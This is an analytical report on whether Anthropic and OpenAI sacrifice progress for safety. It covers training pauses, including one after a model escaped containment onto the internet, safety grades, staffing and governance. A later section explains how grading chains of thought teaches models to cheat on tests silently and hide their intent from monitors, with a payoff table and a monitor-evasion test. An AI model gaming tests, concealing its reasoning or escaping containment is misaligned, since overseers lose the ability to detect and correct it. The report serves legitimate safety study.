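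| Anthropic, August | Its models' break-ins during cyber evaluations | Outside cyber evaluations, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk RL environments | Other RL | Several weeks for most RL, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability in Astra | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Until each type of work moved to more secure systems |
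| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The July attack and the evidence about Astra | RL on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model's escape onto the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
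| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and product releases | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment on 20 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. They found several ways onto the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it restarted. The pause was short but had a real purpose, and the weaknesses show that OpenAI had been training its models behind defences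 that its own agents could break.

OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The day before, OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI therefore probably lost some sales by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but not a whole generation of models. If GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, the standard worked. An outsider who sees only the release can't tell whether that happened or OpenAI lost patience.

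Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic, too, is withholding new frontier models from general release for now. Tech Trenches says the pause will last until Anthropic has better classifiers (programs that detect misuse), and points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it went public.

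### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in all. The company says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also reports that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, though this varies widely between kinds of work. This is a rare public measurement of part of the alignment tax. OpenAI will need the extra computing power for as long as it keeps the monitoring, so the monitoring may eventually cost more than the pauses did.

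OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks while it was under financial pressure. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites reports that the company's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, so the pause spared the products closest to sale.

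Anthropic's delay is longer, at six weeks. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls this "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The evaluation group METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, also estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, Anthropic gives up about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have in a twelve-week delay a year ago.

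The delay sets Anthropic back less than this suggests, because it affects only one stage of one model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei concedes in his notes that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic is also using the delay partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, which a company that cared only about staying ahead would also want to do. The reassignment of staff is a clearer sacrifice. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to alignment, safety, security and monitoring, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 others.

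An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The effect of either delay is hard to check, since only Anthropic knows how quickly it would otherwise have moved.

Investors don't seem to have minded the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but this is poor evidence that caution is good for business. An index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors also knew most of the news already, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October.

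### Two readings of the pauses

On the favourable reading, the leaders of both companies will make sacrifices for safety when they see evidence of danger. We would then expect them to sometimes stop before anything has gone wrong in public, and to extend a pause if the work isn't finished. We would also expect them to be willing to let outsiders check what they are doing, because precautions that a rival can't see won't reassure it.

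On a sceptical reading, the companies were protecting their reputations. If so, pauses would mostly follow public failures, last a few weeks and exclude the products that bring in money. They would become rarer as people forgot the failures, and rarer still when a pause might keep a company from being first.

The dates partly support the favourable reading. Anthropic discarded training in February and froze its RL environments in April, months before it reported any break-ins. Amodei says no incident preceded the company's November delay. OpenAI acted on its evidence about Astra even though that model had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The sceptic can reply that Anthropic gave its account of the February and April decisions on 31 August, when it had a strong reason to appear careful, and that OpenAI announced its decision about Astra only weeks after the attack. Still, a company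 that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to discard training in February over a fault that nobody outside had noticed.

OpenAI's other pauses fit the sceptical reading better. Each followed a failure that had affected systems outside the company or breached its own containment, and no pause in reinforcement learning for models close to release lasted longer than two weeks. But a careful company would also pause after such failures, and a short pause isn't necessarily careless if the company finds and fixes the fault.

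A rough calculation illustrates how much more an unprompted pause should count. Suppose 95% of leaders who care about safety would pause after a public failure, as would 80% of those who care only about appearances. An observer who starts with even odds that a leader cares about safety should move to 54% after seeing such a pause. Suppose also that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second would accept a six-week delay without any incident. Starting again from even odds, the observer should move to 80% after seeing such a delay. The percentages are invented, but on any plausible numbers Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of willingness to be careful than OpenAI's pause in September.

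That assumes the delay is real. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. Yicai's article describes similar doubts about OpenAI in August, when some commenters suggested that "paused for safety" could become a standard explanation for a training run that was going badly. The prospectus offers some reassurance about Anthropic, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, believes that Anthropic moved something.

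January will be a test, though perhaps a weak one. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. An extension would be hard to reconcile with the sceptical reading. If pretraining begins on time, that could mean either that six weeks was enough or that Anthropic lowered its standard. Anthropic could make the result much more informative by publishing its criteria before January and letting METR confirm whether it had met them. It already set strict criteria in the spring, which its product teams had to meet before they could go back to their usual work.

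Exame reports, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, that unreleased models at both companies have become more capable and harder to control. Staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company has made such a decision. Either choice would be a harder test than anything in the table because it would cost far more. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal would still leave some of the danger.

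### Whether a company can be careful alone

Amodei doesn't think companies can solve the problem individually. In September 2026, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with much the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI development. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

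In November Amodei went further and asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and limit the training or deployment of more capable models until safety has caught up. He still opposes a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are too large to forgo and that AI can be built safely.

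Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, has adopted a wait of only 14 days. UNN attributes the difference to investors and competition. Work on alignment and security is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

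The shorter wait is what the race models predict for a developer that is willing to bear some alignment tax but can't bear all of it while its rivals bear none. A developer that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little would also choose the shorter wait. Amodei's support for a law that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals suggests that competition isn't merely his excuse, though this evidence is weaker if he expects no such law to pass.

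OpenAI's leaders have also asked for common limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Such a limit would require measuring how far above human level a system is, which is hard to do before the system exists.

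In September, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training, which a company can do by itself. Before training, there is no finished model to test, so a developer has to argue mainly that its control measures will hold, not that the model behaves well. OpenAI now describes its own practice in roughly this way, saying that it relies most heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. If OpenAI applies its proposal strictly, a weak safety case will be enough to stop a training run. But its own leaders, who know what a delay would cost, decide whether the case is weak.

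Outside evaluators could make that judgement more trustworthy. In October METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. Mowshowitz welcomes the embedded evaluators but writes that neither company is giving them the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also suspects that a company could satisfy a law requiring risk reports with a misleading one without much difficulty, unless someone independent had the power to reject it.

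## Whether larger and more talented developers invest more in safety

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both stopped valuable work for safety reasons in 2026, are two of the largest and most talented AI developers. The first AGI developer will probably be large and talented too, because it will need a lot of computing power and people who know how to use it. If size and talent lead companies to invest more in safety, the first AGI developer should be more careful than the average AI company. But growth could also make a company less careful.

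### What money and talent change

A rich company can more easily afford safety work that costs about the same for everyone. Suppose a thorough set of safety tests costs $50 million per model. That is 5% of a $1 billion development budget but only 0.5% of a $10 billion one. Other costs grow with the company. A model that is used ten times as much, for example, needs about ten times as much monitoring.

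Talented researchers are more likely to notice that a model is gaming its tests, and a company that can't easily replace them has a reason to listen to them. Some of their safety work also pays for itself, because getting a model to follow instructions or resist misuse improves the product. A company with a hundred million users gains more from this than one with a thousand.

However, a company's procedures can fail to keep up with its growth. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A reviewer who could check all of an engineer's code in 2024, and who reads no faster now, could check about 2% of the engineer's current output. AI systems can check the rest, but the company then relies on them to find faults in each other's work.

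Larger companies also run more projects at once. Suppose each team has a 1% chance per month of making a serious training mistake that nobody catches. A company with five teams then has a 5% chance of at least one each month, while a company with 50 teams has a 39% chance. The larger company would need an error rate per team about ten times lower to be equally safe. It could therefore spend much more on safety and still be more likely to make a serious mistake.

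A talented company may also assign most of its talented staff to making its models more capable. People who are good at training models to be honest are usually good at training them to write software too, and better software is easier to measure and sell than greater honesty. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, larger budgets could make a disaster either more or less likely. Theory doesn't settle whether size helps, so comparing real developers is useful.

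### How nine companies compare

In an early comparison from 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute used public information to identify 45 projects that were trying to build AGI, and found that most were not active on safety. He noticed a cluster of corporate projects that aimed to benefit humanity and worked on safety, and a cluster of academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge and did not work on safety. An updated survey in 2020 found 72 projects, and again most were not active on safety. The corporate projects' work on safety is weak evidence that resources help, because those projects also had different aims from the academic ones.

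The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer developers in much more detail. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

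| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

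The top three are also the three leading developers, and in mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked them in the same order by capability. A rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For nine companies,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/720,

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks. If the other six companies all rank below the leading three in capability, the correlation depends only on their order among themselves.

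| Order of the other six by capability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same as their safety order | 1.00 |
| xAI fourth, the rest in their safety order | 0.90 |
| Random (average) | 0.71 |
| Opposite of their safety order | 0.42 |

The correlation is therefore positive however the other six developers are ordered, but much of it comes from the leading three. It would average 0.71 even if capability were unrelated to safety among the other six. With nine developers, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so only some of these orders would pass. The order of the top three also changes quickly. If Google were first in capability, followed by Anthropic and OpenAI, the correlation could range from 0.37 to 0.95.

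The same three companies are still unlikely to lead both lists by chance, which would happen once in 84 times if the rankings were unrelated. But something other than capability or size may explain the overlap. The five companies that answered the institute's survey all scored higher than the four that didn't. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers gave the reviewers evidence about others. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey. A large company can spare people to fill in questionnaires and write long policies, which raises its grade whether or not its models become safer.

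The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. Z.ai, for example, has published no safety framework but reported having every element of emergency response that the survey listed, including a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI answered that it was still implementing its own framework. OpenAI received the second-highest grade in the industry, but a month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, its agents attacked Hugging Face. A high grade therefore didn't guarantee that a company could contain its models.

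Google and Meta have made large profits for many years, while Anthropic began only in 2021, yet Anthropic has the highest safety grade and Meta is far behind. Money alone therefore doesn't explain the grades well. A better explanation may be that people who worried early about AGI founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their worry led them both to start work on AGI early and to hire safety researchers. In that case, giving Meta more talented staff wouldn't make it as careful as Anthropic. Even founders' worries may not be enough. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he started xAI, but the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

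Mistral, the French company in last place, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify, so it has less control over how people use them. The objection is fair where grades depend on how a company runs its own service. But Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst on a new tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. So Mistral's low grade may reflect a real difference in safety as well as unsuitable criteria, although the tracker's result concerns open models in general.

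The existential safety grades matter most for AGI because they cover a company's strategy and research for controlling systems at or above human level. No company scored above D+. The four companies with the highest overall grades had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some because of what competitors might do. Larger developers may do more on safety than smaller ones and still do much less than AGI requires.

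### Safety staff and computing power

Grades measure investment only indirectly. The number of people and the amount of computing power that a company devotes to safety would be more direct measures, but companies publish little about either.

In early 2023, by one count, about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees (less than 2%) worked on its scalable alignment team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI apparently wanted to hire more of these researchers but couldn't find enough good ones. By rough estimates, 300 people worldwide were researching alignment, compared with at least 100,000 researching machine learning. A shortage of suitable people may have limited safety work at the time as much as a shortage of money did.

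Three years later, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. OpenAI listed eight teams or projects, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for scheming, but gave no headcount. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without saying how many people were on them.

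The number of engineers that Anthropic has since moved to safety and security measures the change in staffing, not the total, and security engineers don't necessarily do alignment research. To compare companies of different sizes, outsiders would need to know how many alignment researchers and how many researchers overall each company has, with safety work defined the same way at every company.

Computing power is just as hard to compare. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. That 73% includes any safety research, but the figure doesn't separate it from capability research. Gan's main scenario assumes a 5% share for safety. For comparison, Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to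 safety and ethical use. If a lab applied this to computing power and used 73% for research, safety would get about 24% of the total.

Moving computing power from capability research to safety might delay capability less than one would expect. In Gan's scenario, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so doubling the computing power speeds research up by only 41%. Suppose a lab uses 68% of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety. If it moved ten percentage points from capability to safety, computing power for safety would triple, while capability research would slow by about 8%. Six months of capability work would take about two weeks longer. A developer with a lead of several months could absorb this alignment tax.

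A lab could also take the computing power from its customers, which would reduce their service but let capability research keep its pace. Gan compares how much taking computing power from each source would reduce the danger for a given loss of service to customers, including the loss from better models arriving late. Capability research is the better source once it uses more than about 64% of the computing power, even if customers could use everything it freed when it ended. According to the accounts Gan cites, the lab is above that level. A regulator could act on this comparison, but a company would also consider the danger of falling behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to take the computing power from customers instead, or not to move any.

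The calculation also leaves out what a company has already promised to spend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Much of that may not be available for safety, because Anthropic also has long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power, which Mint puts at $900.9 billion. About half is due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate.

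Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay its bills. A smaller company with fewer commitments could stop for a year and mainly fall behind its rivals, while Anthropic might have trouble paying for its data centres. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A prospectus is written for investors and can be expected to emphasise growth, but people who buy shares on that basis may object if the company later slows down.

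Anthropic has some legal protection against such objections. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. This allows its directors to give up profit for safety, but doesn't specify how much.

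### Whether staff can make a company careful

Employees may be able to push a company to use its resources for safety. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so losing an employee could now cost the company more. But Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and engineers whose work AI can do are easier to replace. The employees with the most influence are probably those whose judgement the company still needs, such as senior researchers.

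Anthropic's staff will also have a small formal role once its shares are on the market. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects directors who will make up a majority of the board. The seven founders will together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and employees will get a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. On his reading, employees could protect the trust by refusing to join the founders against it, but they couldn't force the founders to slow down. He also thinks the trust looks more like an ordinary good governance body than one concerned with AI safety.

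Staff can also put pressure on their employers in public. In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei gave his essay on slowing development almost the same title, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators. The letter may have contributed to this, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month the letter appeared, which gave both companies another strong reason to act.

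Resigning is a form of pressure that requires more sacrifice, and it has a mixed record. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, the company disbanded his team instead of giving it more computing power. When David Robinson resigned, OpenAI defended its existing practice. Neither resignation produced an obvious concession.

Resignations can even leave a company less careful. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to an unsafe training run. If ten of them resign over an earlier decision, the objectors' share falls from 30% to 22% (20 of 90), or to 20% if the company replaces the ten with people who wouldn't object. Threatening to leave may therefore be more useful than leaving, although the company won't believe the threat if no one ever leaves.

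Those who leave may also strengthen a competitor. Leike went to Anthropic, so his skills remained in the industry. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI. Their company now has the highest safety grade of any developer, but it also added a competitor at the frontier, which increases the danger in most race models. Whether their departure made the first AGI developer more likely to be careful depends partly on whether OpenAI would have listened to them if they had stayed.

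Leike's move suggests that a reputation for safety can attract talent, though one case is weak evidence. Data on how many safety researchers accept each company's job offers, and how many are still there two years later, would be much more informative. If the effect is strong, companies would have a selfish reason to be careful, because many of the people they attract could also improve their products. But a company that only seemed careful could attract these people too, at least until they joined and discovered what it was really like.

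Staff must also be free to speak if they are to have influence. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written policy on whistleblowing reasonable, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the signer to criticise the company. An employee who expects a lawsuit may stay silent even if the policy promises protection. Talented staff at such a company may therefore recognise a danger without making the company safer.

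### Whether AI could replace scarce safety researchers

A shortage of safety researchers would matter less if AI systems could do their work. OpenAI included a project called "Automating Alignment" in its survey answers. A developer close to AGI would by definition have systems that could do much of what skilled researchers do, so it could expand its safety research by buying computing power, without hiring more people.

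People might still limit the pace. Suppose AI systems do 90% of a safety project 45 times as fast as people could, while people do the remaining 10%, mainly choosing questions and checking results, at their usual speed. The project then takes 12% of its original time, making it about eight times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only ten times as fast.

Capability research might speed up more, because researchers can often tell from a test score whether a new training method has worked. If people have to do only 2% of that research, the same AI systems would make it about 24 times as fast. The ratio of capability progress to safety progress would then almost triple, even though both fields had the same AI labour. A developer could correct this by giving safety research more computing power, or by moving some of its best people from capability research to checking the AI systems'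 safety work.

Checking an AI system's alignment research would be difficult, because a system that has learned to please its graders might produce work that looks convincing but is wrong. If the developer then used that work to train its next system, the error could spread to a more capable model. A company with many excellent researchers has a better chance of catching such an error, as long as it assigns them to look for it.

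## Training mistakes at leading companies

Companies with talented staff and large safety budgets still make basic mistakes when they train models. The best-documented mistake is letting graders see a model's chain of thought, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both done by accident. This is strong evidence about organisational competence because both companies knew the danger, were trying to avoid the mistake by the time of their latest errors, and would have needed very few resources to avoid it.

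### How grading teaches a model to hide its intentions

In one set of experiments described in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI gave a model a partly finished program and told it to make all the program's tests pass. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought, actions and final output was very good at flagging attempts to get round the tests. OpenAI reported that penalising models for thinking about cheating left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught them to hide their intent.

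Suppose a model earns 10 points whenever a program's tests pass. It can honestly repair the program in 30% of its attempts, or it can cheat, which always makes the tests pass. The grader reads the model's reasoning and deducts 5 points if the model writes that it is cheating.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries to repair the program honestly | 3 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 5 |
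| Cheats without writing about it | 10 |

The model therefore learns to cheat silently. A penalty of 10 points would make open cheating worthless, but silent cheating would still score higher than honest work. The penalty can stop the cheating only if the model cannot cheat without writing about it.

A model sabotaging a long and difficult project may have to write out its plan, because it can't do that much reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that grading a model's written reasoning mostly makes it less likely to write down thoughts it didn't need to write down, and does less to improve its ability to reason without writing. Monitors might therefore still catch complicated plots. The greater loss is evidence about a model's motives, since it needs hardly any reasoning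 to leave out a sentence about its goals.

### Anthropic's errors

In a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. This was the company's first known case, and it happened partly because the company had no strict policy against this kind of pressure.

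Anthropic discovered the extent of the problem because outsiders asked about it. While reviewing the report, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had never penalised the model for reasoning about deception or cheating. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first described the pressure on the chain of thought as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and blamed internal miscommunications.

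The discovery weakened one of Anthropic's arguments for trusting the model. During training, mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model wasn't just learning to hide its cheating, since the mentions should then have fallen faster. METR replied that it isn't obvious what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its cheating, and that the pressure on the reasoning made such hiding a more serious concern. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough.

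Anthropic didn't meet the fourth condition for a careful developer here, which is organisational competence. That includes deciding what must be done, and Anthropic hadn't decided clearly enough for its staff to give METR the right answer. It may have been weak on the first condition too, because its leaders would probably have made a rule about unreadable motives if they had thought them a serious danger.

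By October 2025 Anthropic had changed its practice. In the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the company said it believed that nothing in that model's training should actively make its reasoning less faithful. It hoped that training newer models this way would let it rely somewhat more on their reasoning in future safety assessments. From then on, letting a grader see the chain of thought was a mistake by Anthropic's own standards.

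The next mistake was a technical error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood Research puts the share of exposed samples below 0.01%. These samples were concentrated near the end of training, however, so they could still have affected the finished model's behaviour. Redwood argues that once Anthropic noticed the error, it should have reworked its development process, at least enough to prevent the same kind of exposure again.

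A separate and much larger error affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that the reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the RL episodes (attempts at a task) used to train Mythos Preview. The faulty environments involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Redwood applies the 8% figure to all three models.

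Giving reward code access to a model's reasoning is sometimes harmless. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same score whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. But in some cases the reward code with this access included preference models, which score how good a response seems overall. A preference model could easily give a lower score to an attempt in which the model wrote that it was going to cheat.

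Anthropic doesn't know whether the training error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When earlier models wrote long chains of thought, they succeeded about 0% of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable improvement in controlling what the chain of thought contains. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the test can't show whether the error contributed.

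Anthropic says it checked RL environments before using them, looking for opportunities to cheat and for tasks whose instructions didn't match their scoring. It found and fixed many faults this way but never measured how many it missed. The fourth condition had failed again, this time because the company didn't do what it had decided to do. Anthropic admits that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It rebuilt its system for RL environments that spring but found more faults in the environments after July.

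### OpenAI's disclosure

While criticising Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write about their intention to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that some of the company's staff were working hard to preserve this openness.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically, and a scan of past training runs showed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts.

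OpenAI then looked for damage, and Redwood Research reviewed the results. Letting the graders see the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to their scores. OpenAI's measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it graded chains of thought, to see how much grading it would take to change them. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

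OpenAI met the first condition, at least for this danger, since it had published a warning about it a year earlier, but it failed the fourth. Redwood's praise also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's competence. Redwood knew the subject well and had contacts at OpenAI, but the models' behaviour and the staff's efforts looked the same as they would have if the training had gone to plan.

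### How easily the companies could have caught the errors

Redwood suggests a simple check, in which someone reads 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If a fraction p of all samples contain the chain of thought, the probability that none of n random samples does is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For Mythos Preview, this is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The table compares the three technical errors, using 0.01% as the upper limit for the small error in Opus 4.6.

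| Error | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples catch it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Opus 4.6, small error | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

A reader who knew to look for exposed reasoning would almost certainly have found the largest error in an afternoon. Redwood Research adds that developers may not have a representative sample of their environments before they train the first model on them. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same error, so checking their training could have prevented it in Mythos Preview.

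Reading samples at random would rarely catch the smallest error, but a developer can choose its samples better. If all the exposed samples were in the last 1% of training, they would make up 1% of the samples there. Reading 100 samples from that part would catch the fault 63% of the time, compared with 1% for 100 samples from all of training. A fault in an environment's code usually affects most attempts in that environment, so reading one sample from each environment should also find more faults than reading the same number at random.

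Redwood also proposes an automated test that can run on a very large number of attempts. The developer takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought, and scores it again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies, the grader has access to the chain of thought.

Redwood estimates that noticing the large error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but even if they are ten times too low, the alignment tax was tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. A lack of money or willingness to pay therefore does not explain the error well.

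Redwood offers another explanation, which it describes as wild speculation. Many groups at Anthropic may have been building RL environments at the same time, each able to expose the chain of thought by mistake, with nobody responsible for preventing this. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this explanation. If it is right, hiring more people to build environments would have made the problem worse unless somebody also took charge of checking them.

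### How much the errors matter

Anthropic can reasonably say in its defence that its case for the safety of these models didn't depend much on their written reasoning. It has little confidence that any frontier model reports its reasoning completely and accurately, and it also relied on other evidence, such as tests of behaviour and monitoring of what models do. Redwood Research accepts this. It doesn't consider the errors representative of how well Anthropic does safety work in general, and it thinks the company tries harder with the more central parts of its plan.

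Both companies also disclosed their errors, though they could probably have kept them secret. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its account and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. OpenAI's detector may prevent a repeat of the same error. A company that has never reported grading a chain of thought may have avoided the mistake, or it may not have checked for it.

Anthropic had changed its training in 2025 partly so that it could rely more on written reasoning later, and the errors took away some of that opportunity, which weakens the defence. Their effects may also persist in later models, because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, including models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A later model could therefore learn to omit such content even if no grader ever saw its own chain of thought.

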